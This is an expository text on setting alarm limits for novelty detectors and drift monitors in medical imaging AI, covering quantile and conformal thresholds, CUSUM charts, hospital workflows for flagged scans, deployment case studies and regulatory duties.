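Novelty detectors and drift monitors both need a limit on how much variation to accept before raising an alarm. For single scans, the limit determines how many ordinary scans staff have to check for each novel one they find. For the stream, it determines how long a change can go unnoticed and how often the monitor raises an alarm when nothing has changed.

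### Three standard deviations or a local quantile

A simple rule comes from statistical process control, a set of methods that factories use to monitor production. The hospital computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the novelty scores of ordinary scans, then flags any new scan that scores outside μ ± 3σ. If the scores follow a bell curve, this flags 0.27% of ordinary scans, or 0.135% if the hospital flags only high scores.

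Many novelty scores do not follow a bell curve. Squared Mahalanobis distance, for example, can't be negative but can be very large. With ten features that each follow a bell curve, it has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of about 4.5, so the upper 3σ limit is about 23.4. About 0.93% of ordinary scans exceed this limit, seven times as many as would if the score followed a bell curve. The gap can be much wider in practice. In the FDA study of control charts, Zamzmi and colleagues used 3σ limits and flagged 0.9% of ordinary adult chest films in one test and 15% in another.

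They computed those limits from the images that had trained the detector's network. Networks usually fit their training images more closely than new ones, so an ordinary new scan can look more unusual than it is. A hospital can avoid both problems by setting the limit at a quantile of the scores from ordinary local scans that weren't used in training. For example, it could score 1,000 such scans and flag any new scan that scores above the 50th highest. The false-alarm rate is then about 5%, whatever the shape of the score distribution. Using the 5th highest lowers it to about 0.5%.

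Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) set a limit of this kind in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, while monitoring two commercial chest X-ray products in the UK's National Health Service. They used a foundation model to compute an embedding for each film, then measured each embedding's distance from the average with Hotelling's T², in effect a squared Mahalanobis distance. They resampled the films 1,000 times, recorded the 90th percentile of the distances each time, and used the 95th percentile of those 1,000 values as the limit. A limit built this way flags somewhat fewer than 10% of the films used to set it, even if none of them is novel. The flags were still useful because most of the outliers had image quality problems that staff could correct.

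The scans used to set the limits also need to come from the hospital where the model will be used. When Zamzmi and colleagues set their limits on films from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the detector flagged 85% of films from PadChest, the Spanish collection. A hospital that adopted a developer's limits could therefore see most of its scans flagged. Local limits stop those flags but don't improve the model's accuracy on local scans. The hospital should check that accuracy on a labelled local sample before setting the limits, because afterwards the detector will treat local scans as ordinary.

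### Conformal p-values

Conformal inference adds a formal guarantee to the quantile method. The hospital sets aside n ordinary scans, the calibration set, that it did not use to build the detector. For a new scan x with novelty score s(x), the conformal p-value is

p(x) = (1 + number of calibration scans that score s(x) or higher) / (n + 1).

Suppose the calibration set has 999 scans and nine of them score at least as high as the new one. The p-value is 10/1,000, or 0.01. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, give the guarantee for an ordinary scan and any threshold t between 0 and 1:

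P(p(x) ≤ t) ≤ t.

If the hospital flags scans with p-values of 0.05 or less, its false-alarm rate is at most 5%. This holds for any detector and any distribution of scores.

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that the 999 calibration scans and the new one are equally likely to have arrived in any order. The new scan's score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000, so its chance of being in the top 50 is 5%. A new scanner breaks exchangeability. A change of season can too, if the calibration scans come from June and the new ones from January, when more patients have pneumonia.

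The guarantee does not cover novel scans, so a detector can satisfy it and still miss all of them. The p-value is also not the probability that a scan is ordinary. If novel scans are rare, a scan with a p-value of 0.01 is still probably ordinary.

The 5% false-alarm rate is an average over all the calibration sets a hospital might have drawn, so the true rate for the one set it has may be higher. Bates and colleagues use an earlier result to describe this variation. If the scores are continuous, the true false-alarm rate follows a beta distribution with parameters ℓ and n + 1 − ℓ, where ℓ is (n + 1)t rounded down. With 999 calibration scans and t = 5%, the true rate is usually between 3.7% and 6.4%. With t = 0.5%, about one hospital in eight would have a true rate above 0.75%, which is 1.5 times the intended rate. The relative error depends on n × t, so a limit ten times stricter needs about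 ten times as many calibration scans for the same relative accuracy.

Bates and colleagues also show how to adjust the p-values so that the guarantee holds for a chosen share of hospitals, such as 90%. With 1,000 calibration scans, their adjustment raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038 and the smallest possible p-value from 0.001 to 0.0046. The next smallest becomes about 0.006, so a hospital that wants 90% confidence that its false-alarm rate is at most 0.5% can flag only scans that score higher than all 1,000 calibration scans. It will therefore miss more novel scans.

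The method also assumes that every calibration scan is ordinary, which is hard to ensure in an archive with mislabelled files. Suppose five of the 999 are unnoticed knee films with very high scores. A new scan that outscores every chest film but none of the knees gets a p-value of 6/1,000, or 0.6%, so a hospital with a limit of 0.5% misses it. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) proposes a way to remove likely outliers from the calibration set. Removing too many scans would cause false alarms, because deleting ordinary scans with high scores makes other ordinary scans look novel.

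### Three novel scans in a thousand

Even an exact false-alarm rate can be misleading, because its effect depends on how rare novel scans are. The table compares two settings, assuming 1,000 scans arrive each week and three are novel.

| Setting | False flags | True flags | Novel scans missed | Share of flags that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% sensitivity, 5% false-alarm rate | 50 | 2.9 | 0.1 | 5% |
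| 60% sensitivity, 0.5% false-alarm rate | 5 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 27% |

The first setting catches nearly every novel scan, but about 19 of every 20 flags are false. Staff who check so many ordinary scans may stop taking the flags seriously. The second setting produces a manageable number of flags but misses 40% of novel scans, and clinicians may trust the model's answers on those scans.

Over a year, the first setting produces about 2,330 more false flags than the second and finds about 55 more novel scans. The hospital would therefore do about 43 unnecessary checks for each extra novel scan it finds. That may be worthwhile if the model's answers are used directly in treatment decisions, but probably not if a radiologist reads every scan anyway.

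By the same arithmetic, most of the FDA detector's flags would be false when the images it looks for are rare, despite its sensitivities of 98.4% for images that are not chest X-rays and 85.4% for children's films. If three in every 1,000 images were not chest X-rays, it would produce about three true flags and nine false ones. If three in every 1,000 were children's films instead, it would produce two or three true flags and about 149 false ones. Checking the patient's age in the image header would be a much simpler way to catch children's films.

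A hospital could try to limit the share of flags that are false directly. The expected share is the false discovery rate, and the usual way to control it is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It sorts the p-values of a batch of m scans from smallest to largest, finds the largest i for which the i-th p-value is at most i × α/m, and flags the scans with the i smallest p-values. Bates and colleagues prove that, with conformal p-values, the procedure keeps the false discovery rate at or below α, again on average over calibration sets.

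The procedure needs a large calibration set when novel scans are rare. For a batch of 1,000 scans and α = 10%, the i-th smallest p-value has to be at most i × 0.0001. With 999 calibration scans, no p-value can be below 0.001, so the procedure flags nothing unless at least ten scans have very low p-values. To flag just three novel scans, the hospital would need over 3,300 calibration scans. The hospital would also have to wait for the whole batch, which is too slow if clinicians see the model's answer within minutes.

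### Adding up small deviations with CUSUM

A hospital can test for drift by combining the p-values of a day's scans. Fisher's method does this by adding up −2 log p and comparing the total with a standard limit. Bates and colleagues show that this limit gives too many false alarms with conformal p-values, because they all depend on the same calibration scans. If those scans happen to have low scores, every new scan looks slightly unusual. When the batch is three times as large as the calibration set, a test designed for a 5% false-alarm rate has a rate of about 20.5%. Bates and colleagues derive a correction, but the corrected test still treats each batch separately, so it cannot combine evidence from one day to the next.

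A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, does build up such evidence. Prathapan, Samala and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying input data drift in medical machine learning models by detecting change-points*, give the equations for a chart that watches for changes in both directions. Let x_i be the value for day i, such as the mean novelty score, and let μ0 and σ be the mean and standard deviation of the daily values when nothing has changed. Then

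S_hi(i) = max(0, S_hi(i−1) + x_i − μ0 − kσ)

S_lo(i) = max(0, S_lo(i−1) + μ0 − x_i − kσ).

Both sums start at zero, and the chart raises an alarm when either exceeds hσ. The usual settings are k = 0.5 and h = 4.

The allowance k and the reset to zero limit false alarms. A plain sum of deviations wanders further from zero over time, even if the process is stable (Bourazas, 2026, *Statistical Process Control*). Subtracting the allowance pulls the sum down each day, and the reset discards old evidence that the process was stable. For a given time between false alarms, setting k to half the size of a particular shift detects that shift fastest.

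Suppose the daily mean rises by one standard deviation and stays there. Ignoring random variation, each day adds 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 to the upper sum, in units of σ. After eight days the sum is exactly 4, which does not exceed the limit. On day 9 it reaches 4.5 and the chart raises an alarm. With random variation, an approximation in Bourazas's lecture gives an average delay of 8.3 days. When nothing has changed, the average time between false alarms in one direction is about

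[exp(2k(h + 1.166)) − 2k(h + 1.166) − 1] / (2k²).

This gives 338 days between false alarms for k = 0.5 and h = 4. A chart that monitors both directions raises false alarms twice as often, about every 169 days.

The alternative is to apply the 3σ rule to each day's value separately. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, compares the two methods using h = 5 for the CUSUM. The table shows the average number of days until an alarm.

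| Lasting shift in the daily value | 3σ rule | CUSUM (k = 0.5, h = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5 standard deviations | 155 | 38 |
| 1 standard deviation | 44 | 10.4 |
| 2 standard deviations | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 standard deviations | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| 4 standard deviations | 1.2 | 2.0 |

A CUSUM chart detects small shifts much faster than a Shewhart chart and large shifts slightly more slowly, so many users run both. Running both causes more frequent false alarms than running either chart alone.

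These calculations use the standard deviation of the daily value, not of individual scans. With 100 independent scans a day, a shift of one daily standard deviation is 0.1 standard deviations for individual scans.

The calculations also assume that one day's value does not depend on the previous day's. In hospitals it often does, because a flu outbreak or a change of staff lasts for weeks. In an example from Bourazas, a chart designed to raise a false alarm every 200 days on average raises one every 38 days if each day's deviation carries over half of the previous day's. The standard remedy is to fit a model that predicts each day's value from earlier ones and apply CUSUM to the prediction errors.

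### One score at both levels

Zamzmi and colleagues tested the 3σ rule and CUSUM on the same novelty scores. They used a network to extract features from each image, averaged the features of the training images, and measured how similar each new image was to that average. Their main measure was cosine similarity, which is lower for novel images, so the lower limit mattered most. They also tried Mahalanobis distance. The table shows the main results for single images.

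| Ordinary images | Novel images | What the network learned from | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal CT slices | CT slices in the other two directions | Labelled examples of both | 98% | 12% or 15% |
| Adult chest X-rays | CT, MRI, ultrasound and bone X-rays | Healthy and abnormal chest films | 98.4% | 0.9% |
| Adult chest X-rays | Children's chest X-rays | Healthy and abnormal chest films | 85.4% | 14.9% |

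The paper's tables and text give different false-alarm rates for the CT test. The CT result is the least informative about novelty detection, because the network was trained on labelled examples of the slices it was supposed to find. The chest X-ray tests are closer to real use, because the network was trained only on disease labels.

The team also tried an autoencoder, which learns features without labels. For chest X-rays, it caught 91.2% of the other image types. For CT, it caught only 1.4% of the novel slices with cosine similarity and 0.3% with Mahalanobis distance, because the features of all the slices lay at similar distances from the training average and hardly any fell outside the limits. A hospital that tracked only the false-alarm rate, which was just 1.1% with cosine similarity, might have concluded that the detector was working well. Testing it with a few images known to be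 novel would have revealed the problem.

The team simulated a 60-day stream of 100 images a day. In the first 30 days, up to 1% of each day's images were novel. From day 31, the share rose to 3–5% for CT slices and children's films and to 2–4% for images that were not chest X-rays. The 3σ rule did poorly on daily averages. In the CT simulation, it raised an alarm on day 34, but most later days stayed within the limits. In the chest X-ray simulation, several daily averages came close to the lower limit.

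The width of the limits may be part of the reason. According to the paper, they were based on the spread of individual images. If the team used them unchanged for averages of 100 images, the limits were about ten times too wide.

CUSUM raised an alarm two days after the change in the CT simulation and on the first day of the change in the chest X-ray simulation. It also detected the children's films within a day, but it had already raised false alarms before the change. Zamzmi and colleagues suggest that the false alarms occurred partly because some films of older children look like adult ones. That explanation is doubtful, since such films should lead to fewer alarms.

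In the CT simulation in the preprint by Zamzmi and colleagues, the delay increased from two days with an allowance of k = 0.10 to four days with k = 0.50 or 0.75. None of these settings produced a false alarm, but the test lasted only 30 days, and even a chart with one false alarm every 169 days on average would usually have none in that time.

The simulations also test only one kind of drift, a rise in the number of clearly different images. They do not include a small change that affects every scan, such as a software update.

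### CUSUM for the model's performance

A CUSUM chart can also track the deployed model's performance. Prathapan and colleagues tested this in 2024 on a mammography model that had won an international competition. They simulated 60 days with 100 cancer-free exams a day, and the model's specificity (the share it correctly called negative) averaged 83.7%. They then filtered noise from the images, which raised specificity to 87.6%, a shift of about 1.6 standard deviations. They repeated the simulation 1,000 times with different exams.

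| k | h | Average delay | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 3.1 days | 285 days |
| 0.5 | 5 | 4.1 days | 990 days |
| 1 | 4 | 7.1 days | 14,979 days |
| 1 | 5 | 8.9 days | No false alarms |

A larger allowance or limit reduces false alarms but delays detection. The figure of 14,979 days, or 41 years, is uncertain because it is based on only about four false alarms in 60,000 days of data (a thousand runs of 60 days each).

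The size of the allowance matters even more for small changes. In a separate simulation with h = 4, where performance fell by 0.6 standard deviations, the average delay was 26.5 days with an allowance of k = 0.6 and 184 days with k = 1. When the allowance is larger than the shift, the sum tends to fall even after the change, so the chart raises an alarm only after a run of unusually bad days.

The mammography test also shows why a hospital should not track specificity alone. The filter seemed to improve the model, but a model that calls more exams negative may also miss more cancers. The team used only cancer-free exams because cancers are too rare in screening to give a reliable daily figure for sensitivity. A sensitivity chart would have to combine weeks or months of confirmed cancers.

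*Detecting Performance Drift in AI Models for Medical Image Analysis* (Prathapan, Samala and colleagues, 2026) extended this work to the test negativity rate, the share of all exams that the model classifies as negative, which can be measured without labels. When the rate shifted by 1.5 standard deviations, the chart detected the change in an average of five days, with 293 days between false alarms. An average of 40 exams a day was enough to make false alarms rare over a 60-day period. Without labels, though, the chart cannot distinguish a model that has started missing cancers from a group of patients with fewer cancers.

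Luis and colleagues dealt with part of this problem by estimating, for each finding a product could report, how likely a positive answer was given the patient's age and sex. They then used one CUSUM chart to detect a doubling of the odds of a positive answer and another to detect a halving. No simple formula gives the limits for such charts, so they simulated 5,000 periods without drift and chose limits that would raise a false alarm in about 5% of them.

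Most findings stayed stable. A product with ten findings would need 20 charts, and if each has a 5% chance of a false alarm per period, a hospital should expect about one false alarm per period even if nothing changes. A hospital with many charts therefore needs stricter limits on each one, which slows detection.

Prathapan has presented a tool called AIM-CU that computes suitable values of k and h from the false-alarm rate a hospital will accept, so they don't have to be chosen by trial and error. It also estimates how long the chart would take to detect a change of a given size.

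### What a count of flags can reveal

A hospital can also monitor the weekly number of scans that a novelty detector flags as a stream of its own. Suppose the stricter setting in the earlier example normally produces about seven flags a week, five false and two true. A nearby children's clinic then closes, and the number of novel scans rises from 3 to 15 a week. The detector now flags about 14 scans a week.

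A week with 14 flags could be chance, but several in a row are unlikely to be. Bourazas gives a version of CUSUM for counts. To detect a rise from an average of λ0 to λ1, the chart subtracts

(λ1 − λ0) / (log λ1 − log λ0)

from each week's count. For a rise from 7 to 14, this is 10.1. A typical week after the change then adds 3.9 to the sum, so a chart with a limit of 10 raises an alarm in the third week.

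A chart of flags is less sensitive to small changes than a chart of average scores, but it shows staff which scans to examine. Zamzmi and colleagues point out that their drift monitor could detect when X-rays of children start to arrive without revealing that age was the cause. Someone who opened ten of the flagged X-rays would probably see at once that the patients were children.

### What drift does to a novelty detector

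Drift can also make a novelty detector's limit wrong. On the bell curve used earlier, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a limit of 3 gives about 1.4 false flags per 1,000 ordinary scans. If a scanner change raises every score by 1, scans that would have scored above 2 exceed the limit, and false flags rise to about 23 per 1,000. Conformal p-values have the same problem, because scans from the changed machine are no longer exchangeable with the calibration scans.

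A drift monitor would detect this quickly. With 100 scans a day, a rise of 1 in every score is ten times the standard deviation of the daily mean, so it adds 9.5 to the CUSUM on the first day, well above the limit of 4. Even a rise of 0.1, which increases false flags only from 1.4 to 1.9 per 1,000, would trigger an alarm in about nine days. The monitor can warn the hospital long before staff notice extra flags.

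A fall in scores is more dangerous because it reduces the number of flags. Suppose novel scans average 4, with the same spread as ordinary ones, so the detector catches 84% of them. If a software update lowers every score by 1, the detector catches only 50%. False flags almost disappear, so staff may think the detector has improved, but the lower CUSUM would raise an alarm.

When scores shift, the hospital can recalibrate the detector. If every score has risen by 1, raising the limit from 3 to 4 restores the old false-alarm rate. But if the hospital changed only one of its two scanners, a limit of 4 for both would miss some novel scans from the unchanged machine, so each scanner needs its own limit. Collecting a new calibration set of 1,000 scans takes 20 days at 50 scans a day. Until then, the hospital has to tolerate the extra flags or use a rough temporary limit.

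*Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* recommends that a hospital investigate the root cause of an alarm before deciding what to correct. To look for the cause, staff can use the day after the chart's sum was last at zero as an estimate of when the change began, and compare that date with the scanner's maintenance log.

If the cause is a scanner change, the deployed model may need attention too. Many models use a preset threshold to turn a continuous score into a yes or no, and *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* notes that such thresholds are set on the assumption that new scans resemble the validation data. Recalibrating only the novelty detector removes the flags on scans that the model may be misreading.

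Automatic recalibration increases this risk. Zamzmi and colleagues describe limits that adjust to incoming data as an advantage of control charts, although they set the limits in their own tests from fixed training data. Self-adjusting limits would keep false alarms low, but they would also shift with a slow drift without raising an alarm. It seems safer to keep the drift monitor's reference fixed and have a person approve each change to the detector's limit.

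After a repair, the hospital can make the CUSUM temporarily more sensitive by starting both sums at h/2 instead of zero. According to *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, with k = 0.5 and h = 5, this shortens the average delay in detecting a failed repair that leaves a shift of one standard deviation from 10.4 days to 6.4. The average time between false alarms falls only from 465 days to 430.

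## What happens in a hospital when a scan is flagged?

A novelty flag can protect a patient only if it changes what happens to the scan. Suppose a man with a cough has a chest X-ray in an emergency department. The 2018 chest classifier calls the film normal, but the novelty detector gives it a score above the limit. A doctor may open the film within minutes, so the hospital needs to decide in advance what its software does next.

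### Withhold the answer, add a warning or call a radiologist

The software could withhold the classifier's answer, so that the doctor reads the film unaided. This prevents the doctor from trusting a wrong "normal", but a missing answer could also mean that the software crashed, that the film is still waiting or that the classifier found nothing. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (Kadoury, Hussin and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source platform that hospitals use to run imaging AI. If a model does not run on a scan, the platform's worklist shows the reason. A hospital could display a novelty flag in the same way.

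Alternatively, the software could show the answer with a warning. Most flags are false when novel scans are rare, so the answer will often be as good as usual. But the doctor has to decide how much to trust the answer, and the novelty score doesn't measure the chance that it is wrong. A warning with a reason, such as "patient is 4 years old, product approved for adults", is more useful. A rule that checks the file header can give such a reason, but a novelty score based on the distance between feature vectors usually can't.

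The third option is to have a radiologist read the flagged film before anyone acts on it. With 1,000 scans a week and the looser setting from the previous section (95% sensitivity and a 5% false-alarm rate), radiologists would read seven or eight flagged films a day. Each flag adds work unless radiologists already read every film, in which case it only changes the reading order.

The hospital can also combine these options. For the man with the cough, the safest choice seems to be withholding the answer and moving the film up the radiologist's list.

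### The child whose scan stayed in the queue

Appendix B of *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026) describes a UK case that shows what can go wrong when a scan falls outside a product's scope and nothing else changes. The Royal College of Radiologists published the document in March as guidance for National Health Service (NHS) departments.

An emergency department used an AI triage tool to move abnormal head CT scans to the top of the on-call radiologist's list. During a busy shift, a child with bleeding inside the skull had a CT scan. The tool was not approved for children and did not prioritise the scan. The radiographer who took it had noticed the abnormality but told nobody, assuming the tool would flag it. The radiologist found the scan several hours later.

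The College's appendix is inconsistent about whether this happened, first calling the case a hypothetical illustration and later an anonymised clinical example. It names no hospital, date or product, so the case is best treated as illustrative. The risk is real, however, and the College cites a 2022 warning from the American College of Radiology about an AI tool that failed to detect a haemorrhage in a child.

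The appendix also leaves unclear whether the tool analysed the child's scan and missed the haemorrhage or never analysed it. Either way, the scan stayed in the ordinary queue. A triage tool can therefore do as much harm by withholding an answer as by giving a wrong one.

A rule based on the patient's age would have caught this case if it also moved the scan up the queue. The department in the story adopted such a rule, keeping the tool for adults and moving every child's head CT to the top of the list, whether or not it looked abnormal. A novelty detector might also have flagged the scan, but the patient's age is more reliable and was already in the hospital's records.

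To write the rule, a hospital has to know which ages a product covers, which can be hard to find out. The College cites research that found suitability for children unclear for 41% of devices, and it advises hospitals to get written confirmation from the vendor. It also recommends that radiographers back up the tool by reporting critical findings directly to a radiologist or checking that the tool has prioritised the scan.

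### Triage, second reading and autonomous reporting

The right response to a flag depends on who would otherwise look at the scan.

| Use of the AI | Who reads the scan anyway | Effect of only withholding the answer | Safer response to a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage tool | A radiologist, perhaps hours later | An urgent scan may wait its turn | Move the scan up the list |
| Second reader | A radiologist | The radiologist loses a second opinion | Withhold the answer and give the reason |
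| Autonomous reporting of normal films | Nobody, if the AI calls the film normal | The patient gets no report | Send the film to a radiologist |

Novelty detection matters most for autonomous reporting, in which software issues the final report on X-rays it classifies as normal. Autonomous reporting is attractive because radiologists are scarce. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) note in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* that the UK has 30% fewer radiologists than it needs and that an estimated 330,000 X-rays there have waited over 30 days for a report. The company Oxipit has obtained a CE mark, which allows sale in the European Union, for a product that reports normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. Such use is illegal in the UK because the regulations on medical radiation require a human to sign off each report.

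Nash and colleagues cite studies in which software set up for this purpose had a sensitivity above 99% and a specificity between 28% and 67%. If a hospital takes 1,000 chest films a week and 600 are normal, software with 67% specificity would report 402 of the normal films on its own. At 99% sensitivity, it would also report about four of the 400 abnormal films as normal. These figures come from test films, so they are weak evidence of how the software would handle a disease that those films did not include.

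A false novelty flag does less harm in autonomous reporting than in most other uses. The looser setting would send about 20 of the 402 normal films back to radiologists, who would not have to read the other 382. The stricter setting (60% sensitivity and a 0.5% false-alarm rate) would send back only two, but it would miss 40% of novel films, and nobody would look at those that the software called normal. A hospital should probably choose the looser setting for autonomous reporting, even if it prefers the stricter one for other uses.

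The detector can't be the only safeguard, because it will often miss a disease that was absent from its training data if the organ is familiar. Hospitals normally find reporting errors through discrepancy audits, which compare readings, but autonomous reporting leaves no human reading to compare. Nash and colleagues propose that radiologists also report a random selection of the films that the AI calls normal. They expect that incident reports from staff would not be enough, because staff report few problems with medical devices.

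Random checks are slow to find rare problems. If radiologists read 5% of the automatically reported films, and three of those films a week show a new disease, the chance of sampling at least one in a given week is 14%. The first one takes about seven weeks to turn up on average, and the radiologist still has to recognise that something is wrong. But random checks can reveal errors on films the detector doesn't flag, and they give an unbiased estimate of the overall error rate.

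Neither check covers every problem. Nash and colleagues point out that a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss may need a CT scan even if the chest film is normal. Even when the film is familiar to the AI and its answer is correct, a report that ignores the patient's history could delay a diagnosis. UK data protection law may let patients opt out of fully automated diagnosis, so any such service would need a way to send films to a radiologist. Flagged films could be sent the same way.

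### What Mayo Clinic and PACS-AI check

Few accounts describe monitoring in daily practice. One of the most detailed, *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026), describes 17 imaging algorithms that Mayo Clinic developed for its own radiologists. Together they run more than 10,000 times a week, and one that measures body composition accounts for nearly 80% of the runs.

The team monitors the algorithms on three timescales. Every day, software emails IT staff about crashes and high memory use, and clinicians can report errors through a ticket system. Every week, the team examines how often each algorithm ran, how often it failed and whether the scans have changed, using control charts and statistical tests such as Kolmogorov–Smirnov. Once a year, it reviews each algorithm in depth and asks users for their opinions.

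The closest thing to novelty detection is an alert for new values in the data that accompany the scans, such as a scanner model new to the team or a number outside the range observed so far. One scan could trigger it. Like a header rule, it would miss a new disease. It is also part of the weekly monitoring, so it might arrive after a doctor has used the result. Cook and colleagues describe no novelty score computed from the image itself.

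People provide much of the protection instead. Someone reviews the output of every Mayo algorithm. Imaging specialists correct the outlines drawn by four of them, and radiologists accept, reject or send back the results of four others. Review works well for a kidney outline, because a bad one is visible on the image, but a wrong "normal" result is harder to spot.

The weekly counts also showed that an algorithm that maps nerve fibres in the brain had stopped running. Someone had renamed the scan series, so the header rule that routed scans to the algorithm no longer recognised suitable ones. No scan produced an error, because none reached the algorithm. A hospital that uses header rules to reject unsuitable scans should therefore also count how many scans each rule rejects.

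PACS-AI checks individual scans for suitability, rather than novelty, before analysis. Six Canadian hospitals have installed it. At the Montreal Heart Institute, three models for coronary angiograms, X-ray videos of the heart's arteries, processed 413 studies between 6 June and 22 July 2026. Of the 607 resulting jobs, 92 (15%) failed. The platform rejected all 92 before the model ran because the study contained no images of the type the model needed.

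That check stops a model from analysing the wrong type of image, much as a header rule blocks a knee film. It would not stop an angiogram that shows an unfamiliar disease. Kadoury and colleagues describe logs for monitoring input drift, but no novelty score for individual scans.

Clinicians' ratings can also help find unsuitable scans. Over 13 weeks at the Montreal institute, clinicians rated 638 results and were satisfied with 78% of them. In the 140 negative ratings, they cited a missed finding 41 times and the wrong images or the wrong side of the body 19 times, which suggests that some unsuitable inputs had passed the first check. But clinicians rated only 15% of results, and Kadoury and colleagues note that clinicians review suspicious cases more often than ordinary ones, so the ratings do not measure accuracy.

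### Grouping flags to find a cause

Staff can rarely tell from a single flag why a scan is unusual, so they should compare problem scans with one another. Mayo Clinic's experience with a model that outlines arteries in the head and neck shows why. When the model failed to produce an outline, specialists had to draw one from scratch, which raised the median turnaround time from 19 minutes to 44. They reported many of these failures, but each looked like a separate problem. The monthly failure rate rose through much of 2024, while the running average stayed below 5%.

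At the annual review, the team compared failed scans with successful ones and found that the failures occurred when images were very large or slices very thin. Many of the failed scans came from new photon-counting CT scanners, which register individual X-ray photons, but the scanners were not the direct cause because many of their scans succeeded.

Mayo's failures were easy to collect because the software crashed. When a scan is novel, the AI usually still gives a plausible answer, so nobody reports a problem. Novelty flags could provide a list of these cases if the hospital records enough about each one. A useful record would include the novelty score and the threshold for flagging, the software version, the scanner and its settings, the patient's age, the AI's answer and the radiologist's eventual finding. PACS-AI already logs the inputs, output, time and model version for every run, along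 with what the clinician did. It collects feedback in fixed categories because free text is hard to use for monitoring.

Staff can then look for something that the flagged scans share. Suppose the detector flags 42 scans in six weeks, and one scanner takes 10% of all scans. That scanner would account for about four of the flags by chance. If it accounts for 15, it probably has a problem, and staff should check whether its software or settings have changed.

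A new disease is harder to find this way because the flagged scans may have nothing in common in their headers. Staff could instead group the scans by the similarity of their feature vectors and compare the radiologists' findings. Early in 2020, a cluster of flagged films showing hazy patches in both lungs, from patients who had tested negative for known infections, would have been worth reporting to infection specialists. The detector doesn't need to catch every case. If 50 such films arrived each week and it flagged only one in five, the weekly number of flagged scans would still rise from 7 to 17.

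### Restrict, recalibrate or retrain

Once staff know the cause, the quickest response is usually to restrict which scans the model receives. Mayo's team changed the routing rules so the artery model no longer received images larger than 512 × 512 pixels or slices thinner than 0.5 mm. This also removed a delay, because the model had often run for more than an hour on the large images before failing. Specialists outlined those scans by hand while the team developed a new model for both kinds of scanner.

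Recalibration can be enough if the model still ranks patients well. In a mammography example from the Royal College of Radiologists, a routine software upgrade to the X-ray system tripled the share of studies that an AI tool marked for recall, to nearly half, although the AI itself had not changed. Staff set a new threshold for the upgraded system, which brought recalls back to the expected level and kept sensitivity high. Adding novelty warnings to those mammograms would not have corrected the threshold.

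Adjusting a threshold cannot add a missing label such as COVID-19, so an unseen disease may require retraining. For a commercial product, the vendor has to retrain the model on labelled scans of the new kind and validate the result. Updates also carry risks. In an example from the College's guidance, the old and new versions of a tool that measures lung nodules disagreed about the number of nodules in 80% of cases. In about 20% of patients, the difference in measured size was large enough to change follow-up decisions.

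Hospitals can look for such changes by running both versions on the same scans. PACS-AI supplies ten benchmark exams with each model, and each hospital must reproduce the expected results before using the model. Kadoury and colleagues added this test after finding that different versions of PyTorch, a software library for neural networks, could process images differently and change a model's answers.

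Some problems are too serious to leave a model running while staff investigate. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026) presents the consensus of an expert group convened by the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). The group recommends judging drift by its speed, size, cause and impact. A sudden, large change in a triage tool may justify suspending it and notifying the authorities. Closer monitoring and a planned recalibration may be enough for a slow, small change in a decision-support tool.

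The College suggests that if an AI tool's rate of disagreement with radiologists about collapsed lungs rises from 3% to 8% over two audits, the hospital could review the affected cases and monitor the tool more closely until it knows the cause. The College also asks staff to tell the MHRA about incidents that harmed or almost harmed a patient, whether or not the vendor reports them.

### A duty to monitor is not a duty to detect novel scans

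A manufacturer can monitor a product's performance by comparing samples of its answers with radiologists' reports, without testing whether a particular scan is novel. Regulators have focused on performance and on changes across many patients.

The main US document on this subject, FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), is still a draft. It recommends that manufacturers plan how to detect and respond to performance changes after a product goes on sale. The plan may cover shifts in input data, changes in patients and corrupted files. The section on monitoring does not call for a novelty check on each scan.

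The FDA generally does not require a monitoring plan in a 510(k) application, in which a manufacturer shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. It can require a plan for some new types of device and can make one a condition of approval for devices that go through its full approval process. Whatever the route, manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported in October that finalising the draft was among the agency's top priorities for the following 12 months.

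The FDA's *Methods and Tools for Effective Postmarket Monitoring* lists detecting out-of-distribution inputs and monitoring data drift as separate research projects. These projects may produce useful tools, but they do not require anything of manufacturers or hospitals.

In the European Union, AI-enabled medical devices already fall under the medical device regulations. The law firm Taylor Wessing writes that a political agreement of 7 May 2026 confirmed that they are also high-risk under the AI Act. The resulting amendments were in force by 29 July, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Cooley, another law firm, writes that the amendments postponed the high-risk duties for AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Rotalinti and colleagues expect many of those duties to address the risks of drift.

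In the UK, manufacturers have a legal duty to monitor their products after sale, and hospitals are responsible for local monitoring. Since October 2024, radiation regulations have also required hospitals to keep an inventory of software that helps to interpret X-rays, CT scans and other images made with ionising radiation. The inventory must record each product's current version and the year it was installed. A hospital that also records the exact date can check whether a run of flags began around then.

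The MHRA's expert group says manufacturers are mainly responsible for managing drift. Regulators check, through audits and other means, that manufacturers monitor their products continuously, but don't usually do so themselves. The group defines drift as a difference between two batches of data, so one child's film sent to a classifier built for adults would not count.

The College's guidance likewise asks hospitals to monitor changes in their patients, scanners and error patterns, but has no step for testing whether each scan is novel. Its list of questions for suppliers includes one about how they monitor for data drift. A hospital could also ask which scans the product rejects and what the clinician sees when this happens.
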